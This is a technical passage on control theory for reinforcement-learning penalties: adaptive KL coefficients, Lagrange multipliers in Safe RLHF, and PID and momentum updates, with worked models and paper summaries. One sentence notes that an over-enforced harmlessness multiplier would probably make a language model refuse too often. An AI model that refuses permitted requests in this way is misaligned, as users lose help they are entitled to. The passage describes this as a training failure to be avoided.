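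The rule corrects β very quickly. A β that had fallen to 13% of the right value would recover in three updates under this rule, compared with 102 under the later controller. Schulman and colleagues report that the divergence is only rarely far from the target, and that the initial β hardly matters because the algorithm quickly corrects it.

The PPO rule can change β quickly because it controls a different quantity, the KL divergence between the policy before an update and the policy after it. That divergence starts from zero at every update, so it depends mainly on the current β, and the next measurement reflects the full effect of the last adjustment. Ziegler and colleagues measure the total drift from the reference model, which carries over from one update to the next and so depends on many past values of β. Doubling β at every update would be reckless in that loop, because the drift would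 hardly have begun to respond to the first doubling by the time of the fifth.

The two rules also protect against different things. A policy that moves exactly the permitted amount at each update may still be far from where it started after many updates.

Schulman and colleagues tested their rule on seven simulated robotics tasks with three seeds each, scaling scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result on each task gets 1. The best adaptive setting scored 0.74 and the best fixed β scored 0.72. The choice of setting mattered a little less with an adaptive β (0.68 to 0.74 across three targets) than with a fixed one (0.62 to 0.72 across four values). Both penalties scored below PPO's better-known alternative, which removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set fraction. With that fraction at 20%, it scored 0.82. They kept the adaptive penalty as a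 baseline. These results are limited evidence about language models, where the penalty must also keep the policy near the text on which the reward model is reliable.

*KLip-PPO* (2026) describes PPO's adjustment of β as "a dual gradient step". The term comes from constrained optimisation, where a penalty weight rises while a constraint is violated and falls when the constraint is met with room to spare. Repeating this step adds up the errors.

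### Reports from training runs

The clearest published case of trouble with an adaptive KL penalty is in an appendix to *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (Zhu, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which proposes APA as an alternative to PPO and compares the two. In one experiment, Zhu and colleagues trained a 125-million-parameter model on prompts from a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, using PPO with the controller of Ziegler and colleagues and starting from β = 0.05. The reward climbed, then began to fall midway through the run. Their explanation is that the policy had moved so far from the original that the KL penalty came to dominate the reward. Without any KL penalty, PPO reached a higher reward but diverged much further from the original policy. They attribute PPO's occasional drops in performance to the KL controller.

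The sequence fits an integral controller that relaxed the penalty early and tightened it late. At the initial β of 0.05, the policy would have to drift 20 nats to lose one unit of reward, so if the penalty dominates, either the drift is enormous or β has risen considerably. Zhu and colleagues plot the reward and the divergence but not β, so we can't tell which.

The comparison also lacks a run with a fixed β. It tests an adaptive penalty against no penalty, so it cannot separate the effect of the adaptation from that of the penalty itself. Even with a fixed β, the penalty grows when the policy drifts. The ablation covers one seed of the smallest model, and Zhu and colleagues themselves observed instability in PPO without the KL controller. The degradation was milder in larger models.

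*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) reports similar collapses with β chosen by hand. PPO's reward sometimes dropped suddenly, after which the model collapsed and the run failed. The researchers searched over learning rates, batch sizes and values of β to reduce the problem, then trained with three seeds and kept the best models. A drop in reward halfway through training is therefore weak evidence against an adaptive controller in particular.

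The fall in score may not even be a fault. The reward model's score tends to rise with the KL divergence, so we should expect the score to fall when a controller brings the divergence back down after an overshoot. Zhu and colleagues plot that score, which doesn't show whether the text became better or worse.

The cause is easier to trace in Hugging Face's reproduction of the original experiments. With the larger version of GPT-2 and a target of 6 nats, the KL divergence spiked early in training, reaching 17.5 nats in one run, nearly three times the target. The relative error was then 1.9, but the rule capped it at 0.2 and raised β by about 2% per update, the same increase as at 7.2 nats.

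Hugging Face traced the spikes to the optimiser, although they look like overshoot. OpenAI's code used the TensorFlow version of Adam, an algorithm that sets the size of each parameter update, and the reproduction used PyTorch's. The two place a small constant differently in the formula, which makes PyTorch's early updates more aggressive. After two passes over the first batch of data, PyTorch's policy had changed about six times as much as the original, by an estimate of the KL divergence. When the engineers wrote their own TensorFlow-style Adam, the change matched the original closely and the large spikes went away, without any change to the controller. β was falling by 2% per update, which can't have helped, but the optimiser caused the spikes, and a controller that could change β by only 2% per update was too slow to prevent them.

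In a thread on Ray's forum, *PPO training, kl loss divergence and stability problems*, a user training an agent to steer a spacecraft reports that some configurations learned well for a while before the KL coefficient β and the KL loss suddenly became erratic and the gradients exploded. The thread does not establish a cause. The controller adjusts β in response to the measured KL, so the erratic β could be a result of the exploding gradients as easily as their cause.

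The controller remains a reference point even though many developers have since returned to a fixed β or dropped the penalty altogether. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) still calls steering toward a target KL value the "standard" adaptive method when the penalty is part of the reward. For its own penalty, it instead changes the coefficient according to the sign of a training signal taken from a teacher model. The scale of that signal is unknown and differs between pairs of models, so no single coefficient can be right for all of them.

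## Lagrange multipliers as integral controllers

Developers may want to limit quantities other than the KL divergence, such as how harmful a model's answers are or how long they run. In constrained training, an average *cost* C(π) measures the unwanted quantity, and training maximises the average reward R(π) while the cost stays at or below a limit d:

maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

The usual method penalises the cost with a weight λ, called a *Lagrange multiplier*, and adjusts λ during training. The standard adjustment is integral control, which often overshoots, partly because the policy accumulates updates just as the controller accumulates errors.

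### Deriving the multiplier update

The reward and the penalty combine into one expression, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ (C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

Training changes the policy to raise L and changes λ to lower it. While the cost is above the limit, a larger λ lowers L, so λ keeps growing until the cost falls to the limit. While the cost is below the limit, L is lowest at λ = 0, where only the reward remains. If no change to the policy alone can raise L and no change to λ alone can lower it, the policy solves the original constrained problem.

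The slope of L with respect to λ is −(C(π) − d). A step of size K_I down this slope gives

λ(k+1) = λ(k) + K_I (C(k) − d), cut off at zero

The error here is measurement minus setpoint, with d as the setpoint. As long as λ stays above zero, the steps add up to

λ(k) = λ(0) + K_I × (sum of all errors so far)

which is a pure integral controller in incremental form. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, made this identification and drew on control theory to improve the rule. Papers on optimisation call the same step gradient ascent on the multiplier, because they usually write the problem as a minimisation, which reverses the sign.

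λ can come to rest only with the cost exactly at the limit, or at zero with the cost below it. The cut-off applies to the stored value, so a long period under the limit builds up no negative sum. If the cost is the KL divergence, λ does the job of β, except that the controller of Ziegler and colleagues sums errors in log β.

### Two integrators in series

In the heated room, a fixed heater output leads to a fixed temperature because a warmer room loses more heat. A policy may not settle in this way. Each gradient update adds a step to the parameters, so a constant push from the reward keeps moving the policy in the same direction. λ then sets how fast the cost changes, and the cost accumulates those changes.

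This puts two integrators in series. λ rises for as long as the cost is above the limit, so it is at its highest when the cost comes back down to the limit, and the cost keeps falling below it.

Platt and Barr (1988), in *Constrained Differential Optimization*, worked out the dynamics for minimising f(x) subject to g(x) = 0. In continuous time the two updates are

dx/dt = −∇f − λ∇g

dλ/dt = K_I g(x)

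Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

d²x/dt² + A dx/dt + K_I g(x) ∇g = 0, where A = ∇²f + λ∇²g

This equation describes a mass on a spring with friction. The last term is the spring, which pulls x toward the constraint. The matrix A is the friction, which comes only from curvature in the objective and the constraint. Platt and Barr prove that the system settles on the constraint if x and λ stay bounded and A is positive definite, which means there is friction in every direction. In one of their examples, decoding a noisy signal, the objective is linear, and the method oscillated without damping until they added a penalty term.

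The oscillation also occurs in hardware. *Analog Circuits for Constrained Optimization* implements the same method as an electronic circuit, and an oscilloscope trace shows the voltages ringing around the constraint after the constraint forces increase.

### A model with a constant push

The simplest case without friction is a reward that pushes the cost x upward at a constant rate:

dx/dt = 1 − λ

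dλ/dt = K_I (x − d), with λ never below zero

Let d = 30 and K_I = 0.01, with x and λ both starting at zero. The penalty balances the reward only when λ = 1.

While x is below 30, the error is negative and λ stays at zero, so x reaches the limit at time 30 as fast as if there were no constraint. From then on, with s as the time since the crossing,

x = 30 + 10 sin(0.1 s)

λ = 1 − cos(0.1 s)

| Time | x | λ | Rate of change of x |
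|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 30 | 30 | 0 | 1 |
| 46 | 40 | 1 | 0 |
| 61 | 30 | 2 | −1 |
| 77 | 20 | 1 | 0 |
| 93 | 30 | 0 | 1 |

At time 93 the model returns to the state it was in at time 30, so x swings between 20 and 40 indefinitely. As with the adaptive KL controller, this is ordinary overshoot rather than windup.

λ peaks a quarter of a cycle after x does, a lag of 90 degrees. Stooke and colleagues found this phase shift in a training run with a simulated four-legged robot, where the cost and the multiplier oscillated throughout. They tested the rule in Safety Gym, a set of tasks in which robots incur a cost by touching hazards, and saw oscillation or slow-settling overshoot in most of the environments.

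### Choosing the gain

The overshoot in the model is 1/√K_I. Raising K_I from 0.01 to 0.04 halves the overshoot from 10 to 5 and halves the length of the cycle, but λ still swings between 0 and 2. Stooke and colleagues observed a similar pattern. As they raised K_I, the cost oscillations became smaller and faster and eventually disappeared, but the robots earned less reward. With K_I = 0.1, the penalty jumped between its extremes during early training, which held the cost near its limit but interfered with learning the task. They got better results by adding a proportional term, which supplies the damping that integral control lacks.

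Convergence proofs for these methods have relied on λ changing more slowly than the policy, which favors a low gain. If λ changes slowly, the policy has time to settle at a definite cost for each value of λ, as the room settles at a definite temperature for each heater output, and the loop has only one integrator. But in the constant-push model the policy never settles unless λ is exactly 1, and lowering K_I to 0.0001 raises the overshoot to 100. Stooke and colleagues point out that when the multiplier updates slowly, training can produce many policies that violate the constraint before the penalty takes full effect.

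### Discrete updates and the last policy

Real training moves in discrete steps, which can turn a steady oscillation into a growing one. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) analyse the case without curvature in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*. If each step computes both updates from the old values, it multiplies the distance from the solution by √(1 + α²σ²), where α is the step size and σ is the strength of the coupling. In the constant-push model with steps of one time unit, the distance grows by 0.5% per step, or about 37% over a full cycle, but the cut-off at zero stops this growth from carrying over to the next cycle.

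*On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that the swings stay bounded in such problems if the two updates alternate, each using the latest value of the other, but the swings do not necessarily die out.

Theory often guarantees only that the average over all steps converges. In the constant-push model, x averages exactly 30 over a cycle but equals 30 only at the moments it crosses that value. Li and colleagues object that developers deploy the last policy of a run, and that policy's cost depends on where in the cycle training stopped.

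A KL penalty adds friction by pulling the policy back toward the reference model, but it may not add enough. The standard updates diverged in an example from Li and colleagues with two possible answers, where the better-scoring answer may appear at most 30% of the time and β is 0.05. Near the solution, each policy step is proportional to 1 − λ − 0.05z, where z is the change in the log-odds of the better-scoring answer. This is the constant-push model with a weak pull toward the reference model. In a linear approximation with their step sizes, the swings grow by about 2% per step if the policy and λ updates both use old values, and shrink by about 1.5% if the updates alternate. A β above about 0.13 would damp the swings in either case. Divergence is thus a real risk, but it depends on details that differ between training programs.

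### When the policy cannot meet the limit

If no policy can bring the cost down to the limit, the error stays positive and λ grows without bound. *Towards Constraint-aware Learning for Resource Allocation in NFV Networks* (2024) states this as a formal proposition. Platt and Barr describe the same behaviour when two constraints contradict each other, such as x = 0 and x = 1. In that case, x settles at a compromise value while the multipliers go to plus and minus infinity. Platt and Barr suggest capping the multipliers.

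A limit that the policy merely takes a long time to meet has a similar effect. According to *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a constraint on behaviour that takes long to discover can make its multiplier very large, which makes the policy updates very large and destabilises learning. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) notes that a tight limit and an unsafe initial policy can also make the accumulated error rise quickly.

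Stooke and colleagues divide the objective by 1 + λ to keep the size of the updates constant. The reward then has weight 1/(1 + λ) and the cost has weight λ/(1 + λ), so the actuator saturates. The cost has 90% of the weight at λ = 9 and 99% at λ = 99, so further increases hardly affect the policy. But λ keeps growing, which is integral windup.

Overshoot occurs when the constraint becomes attainable. Suppose that x in the constant-push model cannot fall below 32, and that λ starts at 1. The remaining error of 2 raises λ by 0.02 per unit of time, so λ reaches 3.5 after 125 units. If the policy then learns to comply, x starts falling at a rate of 2.5, passes the limit almost at once and drops to about 5 before rising again. Every further 100 units of waiting would add about 20 to the drop.

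Sohrabi and colleagues describe this over-enforcement as a general fault of gradient ascent on λ, and show it in a task that trains a network to be sparse. The multiplier grew too large and made the network much sparser than required. If the constraint instead limits harmful answers, the model would probably refuse too often, since a refusal is usually safe but unhelpful.

### Safe RLHF

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) brought the multiplier method to language models in *Safe RLHF*. Annotators compared pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and labelled each answer safe or unsafe. The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness comparisons and a separate *cost model* on the harmlessness comparisons and safety labels. The cost model's score is meant to be positive for harmful answers and negative for safe ones.

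Dai and colleagues initially aim for every answer to have a cost of at most zero. Since reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this, they constrain the average cost instead, which allows very safe answers to offset some harmful ones. They set the limit on the average to 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the two later rounds.

The policy update divides by 1 + λ, as in the method of Stooke and colleagues. The KL penalty has a fixed β of 0.1, split evenly between the reward and the cost, so its weight in the combined update stays at 0.05 whatever λ is. The multiplier follows

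ln λ(k+1) = ln λ(k) + α λ(k) e(k)

where e(k) is a moving average of the cost minus the limit, and α is 0.01 in the first round and 0.04 later. The averaging adds delay to a loop that already tends to overshoot.

The extra factor of λ on the right makes this rule behave differently from both the plain multiplier update and the adaptive KL controller. For small steps it amounts to

1/λ(k) ≈ 1/λ(0) − α × (sum of all errors so far)

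The rule in *Safe RLHF* is still integral control, but 1/λ, rather than λ, changes in proportion to the accumulated error. If λ starts at 1, α is 0.01 and the cost stays 1 above the limit, the plain update brings λ to 2 after 100 steps. Under the *Safe RLHF* rule, λ reaches 2 after about 50 steps and 10 after about 91, and passes 1,000 before step 110. An unattainable limit would therefore make λ explode fairly quickly, although dividing by 1 + λ limits the size of the policy updates.

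The rule is correspondingly slow when λ is small. If a long safe period has reduced λ to 0.1 and the cost then rises to 1 above the limit, λ takes about 900 steps to return to 1 at α = 0.01.

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that follows instructions, and trained it in three rounds. The share of harmful answers on their evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human evaluators also rated the final model as more helpful. These gains can't be attributed to the controller alone, because each round also brought new comparisons and new reward and cost models, and from the second round the researchers added prompts that had provoked harmful answers.

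Dai and colleagues compared the adaptive λ with seven fixed penalty weights from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 5 or more and of 0.5 or less improved one quality but worsened the other, and weights of 1 and 2 still did worse than the adaptive λ, with GPT-4 as the judge. These results favour adjusting the weight over fixing it, but they tested no values between 1 and 2. They also plot λ and the average cost for the first round, and report that λ becomes smaller once the model meets the limit, as it should under integral control.

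### Later work on language models

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Safe RLHF-V*, extended the method to models that take images as well as text, and found training highly unstable. When a run stalled, they often could not tell whether the cause was poor preference data, poor training settings or the constrained method itself. They added what they call a budget bound to reduce the instability, and report gains of 34.2% in safety and 34.3% in helpfulness. The instability is consistent with a poorly damped loop, but the other possible causes they list make it hard to attribute to the multiplier.

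Li and colleagues tested the multiplier more directly, again with Alpaca-7B and with the reward and cost models released by Dai and colleagues. Training with the standard updates ended with degraded safety, while a version that extrapolates from the last two errors met the constraint and kept a competitive reward. They deliberately chose large step sizes to make the standard method unstable. Their step size for the multiplier was 0.5, compared with 0.01 to 0.04 in *Safe RLHF*, and the policy's learning rate was about five times as high. The test shows that the loop can become unstable when training a language model, but not that it does so at ordinary settings. The evaluation also used the same reward and cost models as training, so it cannot show whether people would find the answers safer.

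Other researchers use the same controller to limit the length of a model's reasoning. In *Leash* (2025), the error is the average length divided by the target, minus one. Liu, Zhao and colleagues started from the same rule in *LACONIC* (2026) and found that it drove the policy toward extremely short answers. They explain that a penalty proportional to length rewards further shortening whenever λ is positive, even for answers already within the budget.

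Their training algorithm probably makes this worse. It scores each answer relative to other answers to the same prompt and divides the differences by their standard deviation. If all the answers to a prompt are correct, only the length penalty distinguishes them, and the division cancels the multiplier λ. A multiplier of 0.01 then pushes toward shorter answers as hard as a multiplier of 1, so the controller cannot reduce this pressure gradually.

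Liu and colleagues changed the penalty so that it applies only to tokens over the budget, and capped λ. The multiplier still responds to the plain average length, so short answers can offset long ones. With a budget of 2,000 tokens, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model went from 5,176 to 2,462 tokens per answer on four mathematics benchmarks, while its average accuracy fell from 51.1% to 50.3%. Ordinary reinforcement learning without a multiplier reduced the length to 3,484 tokens and the accuracy to 48.4%.

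*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains against reward and cost models from the *Safe RLHF* project but keeps the multiplier between zero and a fixed maximum, while *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces it with a fixed penalty. Oscillation is a familiar problem outside language models too. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the instability a broadly recognised challenge even for methods with a single multiplier, and *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes oscillation near the constraint boundary as common.

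## What the proportional and derivative terms add

An integral controller raises λ for as long as the cost is above its limit, so λ is too high by the time the cost comes back down. Stooke and colleagues add the other two terms of a PID controller:

λ = K_P e + K_I × (sum of all errors so far) + K_D × (latest change in e), cut off at zero

The error e is the measurement minus the setpoint, here the average cost minus its limit d. Since d is constant, the latest change in e equals the latest change in the average cost.

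The proportional term damps the oscillation. The derivative term slows the loop down and reduces the overshoot, but it does not damp anything by itself. Engineers don't usually expect this of derivative action. It happens because of how a multiplier acts on a policy.

### Friction from the proportional term

In the constant-push model, the reward pushes the cost x upward at a rate of 1, the penalty pushes it down at a rate of λ, and the limit is 30. Write y for x − 30. With proportional and integral terms, λ is K_P y plus an integral that grows at the rate K_I y. Differentiating dx/dt = 1 − λ gives

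d²y/dt² + K_P dy/dt + K_I y = 0

The proportional term adds friction of strength K_P to the mass on a spring from the integral-only model. It changes λ in step with y, and a change in λ changes the speed of y, so K_P multiplies dy/dt.

Take K_I = 0.01 as before and K_P = 0.2. While x is below 30, both terms are zero or negative and λ stays at zero, so x still reaches the limit at time 30 and at full speed. After that, with s as the time since the crossing,

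y = s e^(−0.1 s)

The overshoot peaks at 3.7 instead of 10, and x then falls back to 30 without passing below it. λ peaks at 1.14, compared with 2 under integral control. λ starts to fall at s = 20, while x is still 2.7 above the limit. Under integral control, λ cannot fall while x is above the limit.

Integral control alone would need K_I = 0.074 for the same peak, and the oscillation would still never end.

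A proportional gain of 0.2 is the smallest that prevents oscillation here. Sohrabi and colleagues give the general formula for one variable and one constraint:

K_P = (2 |a| √K_I − h) / a²

where h is the curvature of the objective and a is the slope of the constraint. The constant-push model has h = 0 and a = 1, so the formula reduces to 2√K_I. An objective with curvature of its own needs less help from the controller.

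A policy has millions or billions of parameters, and the friction acts on only one combination of them. For minimising f(x) subject to g(x) = 0, the setting of Platt and Barr, Stooke and colleagues derive

d²x/dt² + (A + K_P ∇g ∇gᵀ) dx/dt + K_I g(x) ∇g = 0

The matrix A is the friction from the problem's curvature. The new matrix ∇g ∇gᵀ has no negative eigenvalues, so it can add friction but not remove it. It resists only movement that changes the constrained quantity.

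The extra friction can also stabilise problems on which integral control alone always fails. *A New Framework for Constrained Optimization via Feedback Control of Lagrange Multipliers* (Cerone, Fosson and colleagues, 2025) gives the small example of minimising (x₁² − x₂²)/2 subject to 2x₂ = 0. The solution is x₁ = x₂ = 0, but the objective improves whenever x₂ moves away from zero. The system diverges for every positive K_I under integral control alone, but converges for every positive K_I once K_P is above 1/4.

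Cerone and colleagues also prove that proportional-integral control converges exponentially from any starting point if the constraints are linear, the objective is strongly convex (it curves upward everywhere by at least some fixed amount), and K_P is less than 2K_I divided by the objective's largest curvature. Neural network training meets neither of the first two conditions, so the theorem doesn't guarantee convergence there.

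### Inertia from the derivative term

With all three terms, the constant-push model becomes

(1 + K_D) d²y/dt² + K_P dy/dt + K_I y = 0

K_D now multiplies the acceleration, as mass does in a mechanical system. A derivative gain of 3 makes the cost behave like an object four times as heavy.

In textbook examples, the control signal is often a force, and derivative action damps the motion because a force that opposes speed acts as friction. The multiplier λ instead sets the policy's speed, since each gradient step moves the policy by an amount that depends on λ. A term that opposes speed therefore just lowers the speed. Cerone and colleagues prove more generally that, in gradient methods, the multipliers directly affect the constraints' first rate of change, provided that the constraints' gradients are linearly independent. Control engineers call this a relative degree of one.

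With K_D = 3 and no proportional term, λ equals three times the speed on the way up. The speed equals 1 − λ, so x climbs at 0.25 and reaches the limit at time 120 instead of 30. It then overshoots by 5 instead of 10, because it arrives more slowly. The oscillation still continues forever, and each cycle takes twice as long.

| K_P | K_D | Time at which x reaches 30 | Overshoot | What happens next |
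|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30 | 10 | Swings of 10 that never die out |
| 0.1 | 0 | 30 | 5.5 | Dips 0.9 below the limit, then settles |
| 0.2 | 0 | 30 | 3.7 | Returns without a dip |
| 0.4 | 0 | 30 | 2.2 | Returns without a dip, but slowly |
| 0 | 3 | 120 | 5 | Swings of 5 that never die out |
| 0.2 | 3 | 43 | 2.7 | Dips 0.4 below the limit, then settles |
| 0.4 | 3 | 36 | 1.8 | Returns without a dip |

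Adding the derivative term to a proportional gain of 0.2 lowers the overshoot from 3.7 to 2.7 but brings back a small oscillation. The derivative term acts like added mass, which needs more friction, and doubling K_P provides it. The two terms work well together, partly because the proportional term is negative far below the limit and cancels the derivative term there. The controller then slows x only on the last part of the climb, so the approach takes 36 or 43 units of time instead of 120.

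The equations assume that the controller has the cost's current rate of change, but a training program has only the change since the last measurement, which makes a large K_D dangerous. In the constant-push model without the cut-off at zero, each change in x would equal 1 − K_D × (the previous change). If K_D is greater than 1, the changes alternate in sign and grow, however short the steps are. Averaging past changes prevents this for moderate gains and also limits the noise that derivative action amplifies.

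Stooke and colleagues show that, for a policy with many parameters, the derivative term also adds a force that depends on how the constraint curves along the direction in which the parameters are moving. This force lets the controller anticipate where the cost is going, but they warn that it may be prone to instability.

### Results on simulated robots

The algorithm of Stooke and colleagues keeps the integral at zero or above and uses a one-sided derivative:

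Δ = C − d

∂ = C − C_previous if the cost has risen, and 0 otherwise

I = I + Δ, cut off at zero

λ = K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂, cut off at zero

The one-sided derivative term raises the penalty when the cost is rising but does not lower it when the cost is falling. It also acts while the cost is below the limit, when the other terms are usually inactive.

The controller was tested with PPO on four Safety Gym tasks, using robots that ranged from a simple point robot to Doggo, which has four legs and 12 joints. In each 1,000-step episode, the robot has to reach goals or press buttons, often with hazards in its way. The cost limit per episode ranged from 25 to 200.

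In the Doggo button task, integral control with K_I = 0.01 produced large oscillations at cost limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200. Adding K_P = 1 damped them at all four limits, and the robot still earned good rewards. In the harder Doggo goal task, proportional gains of 0.25 and 1 reduced most of the oscillation to the noise level for K_I above 0.0001, and rewards stayed fairly high when K_I was below 0.1.

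Stooke and colleagues compared settings by adding up the constraint violations over all of training, with four runs per setting. Proportional control lowered this total in all four tasks when K_I was below 0.1. Above that, the fast integral term dominated. With proportional control, K_I no longer has to be chosen carefully, since a wide range of values gives both few violations and high rewards.

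Proportional control also avoids the jumps in the penalty that reduced the robots' reward at K_I = 0.1. With K_I = 0.001 and a proportional term, the weight on the cost stayed fairly steady and the policy could learn from the reward at every update. Similarly, in the constant-push model, adding a proportional term makes λ rise to 1.14 and settle instead of swinging from 0 to 2.

The right values for all these gains depend on the scale of the reward. If every reward is ten times as large, the multiplier needed to balance it is also ten times as large, and gains tuned on the old scale are ten times too small. Stooke and colleagues corrected for this by scaling the cost gradient to the same length as the reward gradient. The training curves were then nearly identical with rewards multiplied by 0.1, 1 and 10. Reward models also have arbitrary scales, so gains tuned for one are unlikely to suit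 another without similar normalisation.

### Why derivative control removed the overshoot

Stooke and colleagues report that adding derivative control removed the overshoot in the Doggo button task under both integral and proportional-integral control. In the constant-push model, the derivative term only reduces the overshoot. In two further tests, they raised the cost limit in the middle of training, from 10 to 35 for the point robot and from 50 to 100 for a robot car. The derivative term made the cost rise more gradually and reduced the overshoot in both tests.

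The slower rise is expected with added inertia, and it probably explains much of the result. A cost that reaches the limit at a quarter of the speed has less momentum to lose. Any damping then acts on a smaller swing, and a small enough swing can't be seen in a noisy measurement. Proportional control already supplied damping in one of the comparisons. In the other, damping could only come from the curvature of the problem or the way the program computed the derivative.

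The one-sided form does not explain the difference. In the constant-push model, it gives the same overshoot of 5 and endless swings. The only change is that each fall takes half as long as each climb, because the extra inertia disappears on the way down.

The computation of the derivative matters more. To cope with noisy costs, Stooke and colleagues took the difference between the current cost and the cost 15 updates earlier, then smoothed it with a factor of 0.9, so that each new value counted for a tenth. Together these steps make the derivative about 16 updates old on average. An old derivative acts partly like a proportional term. If the cost oscillates as sin ωt, its derivative is ω cos ωt, and the derivative from τ earlier is

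ω cos(ωt − ωτ) = ω cos ωτ cos ωt + ω sin ωτ sin ωt

The last part is in phase with the cost, so it damps the oscillation as long as the delay is less than half a cycle.

In the constant-push model with K_D = 3, a filter with a time constant of 10 units lowers the overshoot from 5 to 3.9, and each cycle is about 70% smaller than the one before. This assumes that the derivative term can act in both directions. In a real run, the size of the effect depends on the oscillation's period, because a lag of 16 updates adds little damping to an oscillation that takes several hundred.

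A delay in the policy's response makes the derivative term more useful too. Optimisers with momentum, for example, carry part of each update over to the next, so the policy reaches its new speed only gradually after λ changes. If the speed in the constant-push model approaches 1 − λ with a time constant τ, the loop is stable only when

K_P (1 + K_D) > τ K_I

When the derivative is accurate, the derivative term reduces the K_P needed to satisfy the condition. It still cannot replace the proportional term, because the condition fails for every K_D when K_P = 0.

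### Momentum works in the wrong direction

Sohrabi and colleagues prove that leaving the controller alone and updating λ with a standard method for speeding up ordinary training, such as momentum, amounts to adding a proportional term with the wrong sign.

Momentum does not apply an error all at once. With step size α and momentum β (a number here, unrelated to the KL coefficient), an error of 1 raises the multiplier by α immediately, by αβ at the next step, by αβ² at the one after, and so on. The total is α/(1 − β). At any moment, some of the increase from recent errors is still to come, so the multiplier equals that of an integral controller with gain α/(1 − β), minus the part that has not yet arrived. That part is proportional to a moving average of recent errors:

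K_I = α / (1 − β)

K_P = −αβ / (1 − β)²

With α = 0.01 and β = 0.9, K_I is 0.1 and K_P is −0.9, and the proportional term acts on a moving average with a smoothing factor of 0.9. A negative K_P acts like negative friction, so it amplifies oscillations instead of damping them.

When a violation starts to shrink, momentum still raises the multiplier because of the larger violations a few steps earlier. A positive proportional gain K_P instead slows the increase when the violation shrinks a little and lowers the multiplier when it shrinks a lot, even if the constraint is not yet satisfied. Nesterov momentum also gives a negative K_P for any β other than zero. Plain momentum gives a positive K_P only if β is negative, and then only for certain combinations of gains.

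Sohrabi and colleagues propose a controller, νPI, that covers all of these cases. It applies the proportional gain to a moving average of the error with smoothing factor ν, and with ν = 0 it is an ordinary proportional-integral controller. They compared νPI with plain gradient ascent, positive and negative momentum, and Adam as ways to update the multipliers, leaving the optimiser for the model's parameters unchanged.

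### Classification, fairness and sparsity

Sohrabi and colleagues compared methods on a problem with a known solution, in which a linear classifier had to separate two species of iris with the widest possible margin. Each of the 70 training flowers imposed a constraint with its own multiplier. They tuned every method by grid search to get as close as possible to the correct multipliers within 5,000 steps. Only νPI converged to them, and it needed a K_P of at least 1. A larger K_P widened the range of K_I values that worked.

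The other methods oscillated or diverged. Every method that did not diverge still classified all the flowers correctly, so wrong multipliers had no effect on accuracy on this task.

Noise was the main difficulty in the fairness experiment. The researchers trained a small network on census records and required it to give a positive prediction equally often in each of ten groups defined by race and gender. Without constraints, the largest violation was 20%. They measured the constraints exactly, over the whole training set, once per pass through the data. The measurements still jumped from one pass to the next, presumably because the network trained on small random batches.

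With ν = 0, the proportional term amplified these jumps and made the multipliers unstable. With ν = 0.99, which averages over roughly the last 100 measurements, the proportional term helped νPI reduce the violation faster than gradient ascent and reach a higher training accuracy (92.4% against 89%). Both methods ended with a largest violation of about 1.7%.

Smoothing delays the proportional term, so a high setting does not suit every task. On the iris task, which had no noise to remove, νPI with ν = 0.9 did not converge for any K_I that Sohrabi and colleagues tried. They recommend ν = 0 unless the constraint measurements are noisy. In RLHF, cost and KL divergence are both averages over a batch of sampled answers, so some smoothing would probably be necessary.

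The sparsity experiment shows the harm from overshoot most clearly. Sohrabi and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 image classifier and required each constrained layer to keep at most 30% of its parameters. The table compares the overshoot under four update rules.

| Multiplier update | Distance of the layers from the 30% limit, in points | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 5.2 to 27.8 below | 92.0% | 84.1% |
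| Momentum, β = 0.3 | 2.3 to 26.3 below | 91.9% | 82.5% |
| Momentum, β = −0.5 | 7.9 to 26.5 below | 91.9% | 83.6% |
| νPI, K_P = 8 | 1.7 below to 0.1 above | 95.1% | 86.2% |

Under gradient ascent, one layer kept only about 2% of its parameters when it could have kept 30%. With νPI, the same proportional gain K_P worked for every layer.

Raising K_P steadily reduced the overshoot, but beyond some point the network stopped short of the target and remained too dense. Because raising K_P shifts the result in only one direction, a developer can find a good value by repeatedly halving the search range. Sohrabi and colleagues suggest starting with a K_P large enough to have a clear effect, then trying values of K_I around a step size that suits gradient ascent.

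### The link to the augmented Lagrangian

The proportional term turns out to be a new route to an old method. Since 1969, mathematicians have stabilised constrained problems with the *augmented Lagrangian*, which adds a penalty on the square of the violation. In the notation for maximising reward under a cost limit, it is

R(π) − λ (C(π) − d) − (c/2) (C(π) − d)²

This form is for a constraint that the policy must meet exactly. Stooke and colleagues noticed that the squared penalty and their proportional term affect damping similarly. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025) prove in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* that PI control and the augmented Lagrangian method produce the same sequence of policies for equality constraints.

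The proof rests on the gradient of the squared term, which is c(C − d) times the gradient of the cost. The policy therefore responds to an effective multiplier

m = λ + c (C − d)

Suppose λ follows the usual integral rule, with gain K_I. From one step to the next, λ then changes by K_I times the current error, and the second part changes by c times the change in the error. So

m(new) = m(old) + K_I e + c (e − e(previous))

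This is a proportional-integral controller in incremental form, with K_P = c. Both methods compute the same gradient at every step if their starting values match. The result therefore also holds when the policy learns with Adam or another optimiser that uses only gradients.

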